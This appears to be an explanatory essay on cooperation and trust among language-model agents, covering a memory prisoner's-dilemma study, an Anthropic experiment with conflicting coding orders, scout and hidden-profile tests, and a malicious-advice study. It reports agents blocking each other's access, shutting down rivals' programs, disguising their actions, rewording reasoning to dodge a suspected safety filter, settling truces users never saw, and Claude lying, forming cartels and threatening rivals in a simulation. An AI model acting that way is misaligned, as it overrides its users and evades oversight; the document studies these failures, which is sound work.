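In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (April 2026), Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki varied only how much agents remembered about each partner. In their model, which they call a "Social Particle Swarm", 100 language-model agents moved around a flat square. At each of 500 steps, every agent played the prisoner's dilemma with all agents within a certain distance. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the other lost 2. The simulation divided each payoff by 1 plus the distance between the two players, so closer neighbours affected an agent's score more.

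Each agent's prompt gave its position, score and personality ratings, as well as each neighbour's location and current move. It also included a separate history for each neighbour, which listed the time, both players' moves and the agent's payoff for up to three of their latest encounters. The researchers ran ten trials for each length of history, with two Google models.

| Past encounters listed per neighbour | Gemini 2.0 Flash: cooperation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: neighbours in range | Gemma 3 4B: cooperation |
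|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 27.9% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.75 | 56.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.65 | 63.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.48 | 76.6% |

With no memory of past encounters, Gemini agents gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed. When they remembered three, the agents scattered and almost all of them defected. Gemma, a much smaller model, showed the opposite trend. This contrast is less certain than the Gemini result because a revised version of the paper omits the Gemma figures pending further validation. Both models are also well behind current ones.

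To explain the difference, Hishiki and colleagues used a program to rate the sentences in which agents explained their choices by referring to the past, on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Gemini's average fell from about +0.85 without a history to −0.45 with three encounters, while Gemma's rose from about −0.65 towards neutral. The researchers conclude that the two models interpret memories differently. They found the same opposing trends in the first 30 steps, before the groups had settled down, though Gemma's rise was small. But the agents' experiences may already have differed by then, and an agent whose neighbours have defected has negative events to describe. Giving both models identical histories would be a cleaner test.

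The design of the game may also have made memory more damaging. Each agent had a separate history with each neighbour but could choose only one move for all of them. In an example from the paper, a nervous agent has one neighbour that cooperated and another that defected. It moves away from the defector and switches to defection, which also hurts the neighbour that cooperated. That neighbour's history now contains a defection, and it may respond in the same way.

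These histories were exact, unlike the notes in the Village, so faulty summaries can't explain why cooperation collapsed among the Gemini agents. But the histories left out the reasons for each move, so an agent that defected out of greed had the same entry as one that defected just after a different agent had exploited it.

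## Agents with conflicting orders that suspect sabotage

The rules of the Village's sabotage game made some agents saboteurs, so the agents had good reason to suspect one another. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the agents soon treated one another as enemies even though none of them was a saboteur.

### Three orders for one program

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own computer. All three could reach a fourth computer that held a service's backend, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. One agent had orders to move the backend from Python to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

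The three orders could not all be carried out, because only one version could serve as the backend. If the Rust agent puts its version into service, the Go agent finds Rust code where its order calls for Go, and replaces it. The Rust agent then finds its work gone, restores it, and loses it again a few minutes later. A crash might explain one loss, but not why a working program in another language keeps replacing it, so somebody must be doing this deliberately. An agent that thinks it alone has orders for this program can easily conclude that somebody wants to stop it.

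All the models quickly came to believe they were being sabotaged. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access, disguised what they were doing and protected their own versions.

The agents were half right to suspect sabotage, because the others were undoing the work deliberately, but at first only to carry out their own orders. The loss of the Rust version fits both explanations equally well, since a saboteur and a colleague with a different order would both remove it. The Go backend that replaced it is better evidence of a different order, because someone who only wanted to obstruct the move could have deleted the Rust version without writing a whole new backend. The Rust agent could also have considered what would make it behave that way itself, as Raileanu and colleagues' agents do when they guess another player's goal. That method suits partners that are copies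 of one model, as these were, though it goes wrong when partners differ. Here the most likely answer was that the others had an order much like its own.

### Retaliation as evidence

When the agents retaliate, each gives the other more reason to suspect sabotage. Suppose one agent thinks there is an 80% chance that another agent has different orders and a 20% chance that it is a saboteur. The first agent blocks the other's access, and the other blocks it in return. If the first agent expects a saboteur to retaliate this way 80% of the time and a colleague with different orders to do so only 10% of the time, Bayes' rule raises its estimated probability of sabotage from 20% to 67%.

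But the first agent started the conflict, and if it accounts for this, it might expect even a colleague to retaliate 60% of the time. The probability it assigns to "saboteur" then rises only to 25%. Few agents in a real conflict could make this correction reliably, because they may not know who acted first or which of two rivals did what.

A similar conflict broke out by accident. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that agents solving maths problems sometimes started in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many stopped one another's programs and tried to protect their own. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to certain words in their reasoning and changed their vocabulary to avoid it, which could not work because other agents were causing the problem. Anthropic observed only one such conflict in its internal monitoring.

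### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All the agents but one gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours. A reader's summary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, points out that Sonnet 5 came second in truces, so the most powerful models were not always the best at making peace.

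In many of the runs that ended well, the agents stopped treating the interference as an attack and recognised that the others had different instructions. They then left apologies and explanations in files or commit messages, removed whatever they had set up against one another, and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

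Other agents can check a written explanation against what has happened. If an agent writes that its user ordered a Go version, the Rust agent can look back and see that every replacement was in Go. The new explanation should also change what the Rust agent does next, because defences against a saboteur can't reconcile two orders, but asking the users might.

Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they did not consider the other agents' goals. This is plausible, but the runs don't prove it, since the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. Researchers could test it more directly by telling some agents at the start that their colleagues have different orders, then checking whether those agents still escalate.

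Agents that understood the others sometimes still used force. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless contest that would leave the service unusable. Agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before settling the conflict constructively. Some of these runs count as truces because the winner later restored the others' access. The 98% therefore describes how the runs ended and includes some that were not peaceful throughout.

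### Who gave up what in the truce

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the three versions in a performance contest and keep the fastest. In one run, the Rust agent wrote in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win. It modeled its partners well and used this partly to steer them, looking for measures they would accept as neutral and reminding itself not to appear to be choosing the measures for its own benefit. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and handed over the program.

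*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) objects that the agents dropped two of the three users' requirements in an agreement the users never saw. The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed. But the users may have cared about something other than speed. One of them might have wanted Go because the staff already knew it. When the agents stopped and asked for help, the users could still choose among the orders.

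The essay adds that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language beforehand. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from everyday tasks in which each simulated user had a separate agent. In all four settings tested, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group food orders.

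### Four scouts and a liar

The agents with conflicting orders were too suspicious, but in another of Anthropic's tests, agents could do badly by trusting too much. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of that world. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate, always on something that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

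The listener could find the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. Suppose scout C reports that the coast road is clear and scout A reports that it is blocked. One of them must be wrong, but the listener can't tell which. Later C reports that the tunnel is clear and B reports that it is blocked. If only one scout is unreliable, it has to be C, because C is the only scout involved in both disputes.

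Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. Under "trust everyone", the listener averages all the reports. If A reports a speed of 20 km/h on the coast road and C reports 80, the average is 50, so the listener would choose that road over an inland one where traffic actually moves at 40. Under "learn who lies", the listener discards the liar's reports as soon as they have contradicted two other scouts, and so would choose the inland road.

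As the liar gave false reports more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Choosing between two routes at random would give 50%. Across three kinds of task, newer models closed more of the gap in performance between trusting everyone and knowing exactly whom to believe.

The test has only one liar, and *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* suggests trying 30 to 50 sources, with a growing share telling the same false story. In the example, if A and B had agreed to lie, the listener would have dropped C, the only honest scout.

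The listener learns how reliable each scout is, which is a simple partner model, but it doesn't need to learn anything about the scouts' motives. A scout with a broken instrument could contradict two others, just as a liar could. It would probably get unimportant details wrong as well as important ones, which might distinguish it from a liar, but the listener should ignore its reports in either case.

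### One member who knows better

In the hidden-profile test, described earlier with the coding agents, a group had to listen to members whose private facts went against the general view. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All of them know that the first is cheaper and closer to the station, but only one knows that its foundations are cracked. That agent has to realise that its fact is decisive and argue for it, and the others have to believe it without being able to confirm it.

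Anthropic gave each model 400 such decisions and counted a success when most of the group voted for the better option. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 succeeded less than half the time, which is worse than deciding by a single coin toss. The decisions were easy for a single agent with all the facts, so the groups failed because agents didn't share those facts or didn't believe them. The results don't show how often agents failed to mention the private fact and how often the others heard it and ignored it.

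### Why more distrust would not solve both

Training agents to be more sceptical might help them catch the lying scout, but it would also make them more likely to dismiss the colleague who knows about the foundations. Anthropic compares this to turning a single dial, where fixing one problem makes the other worse.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of agents under pressure from users, separates response bias from sensitivity, which such a dial mixes together. An agent accepts a claim when its conviction that the speaker is right exceeds a threshold. Response bias is how readily the agent accepts claims, which depends on the threshold. Sensitivity is how well the agent's conviction distinguishes speakers who are right from those who are wrong.

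Suppose an agent's conviction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 when the speaker is wrong and higher when the speaker is right.

| Agent | Average conviction when the speaker is right | Threshold | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| More suspicious | 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Better judge | 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% |

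The more suspicious agent avoids most false claims but also rejects most true ones. Only the better judge improves on both counts.

An agent could judge a claim better by asking whether it contradicts what others have observed or only adds something they don't know. C's report on the tunnel contradicts B's, while the report of cracked foundations contradicts only the conclusion the group was about to draw. This distinction would help in both of Anthropic's tests, though a liar could get around it by inventing facts nobody else can check. The agent would then need to know something about the speaker, such as their record or their interest in the result. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness.

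More general wariness may also make agents behave worse. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to separate business training. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either kind of training, so the case does not show how much the resistance training contributed.

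### Do the models know better than they act?

Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement isn't always evidence, but that the models aren't disposed to act on that knowledge unless prompted. The scout and hidden-profile tests can't establish this alone, because they measure only what agents do. For example, a listener that follows a liar may understand these general points but lose track of who contradicted whom.

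*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from different developers on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. On their own, the models succeeded 67 to 74% of the time on average. They then received advice from a second model without being told its aim. Helpful advice raised the average to 91%, while malicious advice lowered it by 41 percentage points. Models that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

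The researchers also asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (ideal). On average, every model rated malicious suggestions negatively and helpful ones positively. The models could therefore often recognise bad advice when asked to rate it, even though they frequently followed such advice when they weren't asked. This supports Anthropic's claim, with some reservations. There were only 24 tasks, and an average below zero is compatible with many individual misjudgements. The question may also have prompted an evaluation that the model would not otherwise have made. Finally, a model can judge that an action is bad without understanding why an adviser recommended it.

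Robinson and colleagues also turned the ratings into a partner model. Their system uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is, compares it with an estimate of the agent's own ability, and decides whether to follow the advice. With malicious advisers, the system brought performance back to the level without advice, and it kept most of the benefit of helpful ones. So an outside rule can supply some of the missing disposition if the model's ratings are good enough.

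The conflicting-orders experiment fits Anthropic's claim less well. Those agents suspected one another without being prompted, and they immediately acted on a mistaken belief about each other's motives.

### No shared past

The researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents enough control over the shared computer to lock one another out. As *The Agents Called a Truce* notes, few real tasks combine these conditions, so the results can't show how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use. The agents were also all Claude models, each working with copies of itself.

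The agents had no long shared history either. They met as strangers and interacted only for a four-hour run, a series of at most 15 decisions, or a single discussion. None had records from earlier projects to consult, and Anthropic says agents today have "no colleague who remembers them".

A history of working together could have changed how the agents read the same events. In the blocked-access example, the agent's suspicion of sabotage rose from 20% to 67% because it ignored its own part. If months of good work together had lowered the initial suspicion to 2%, the same mistake would have raised it only to 14%. But an unfair note in a memory file, like the one about Claude Code in the Village, might have raised the initial suspicion to 60%, and the same mistake would then have raised it to 92%.
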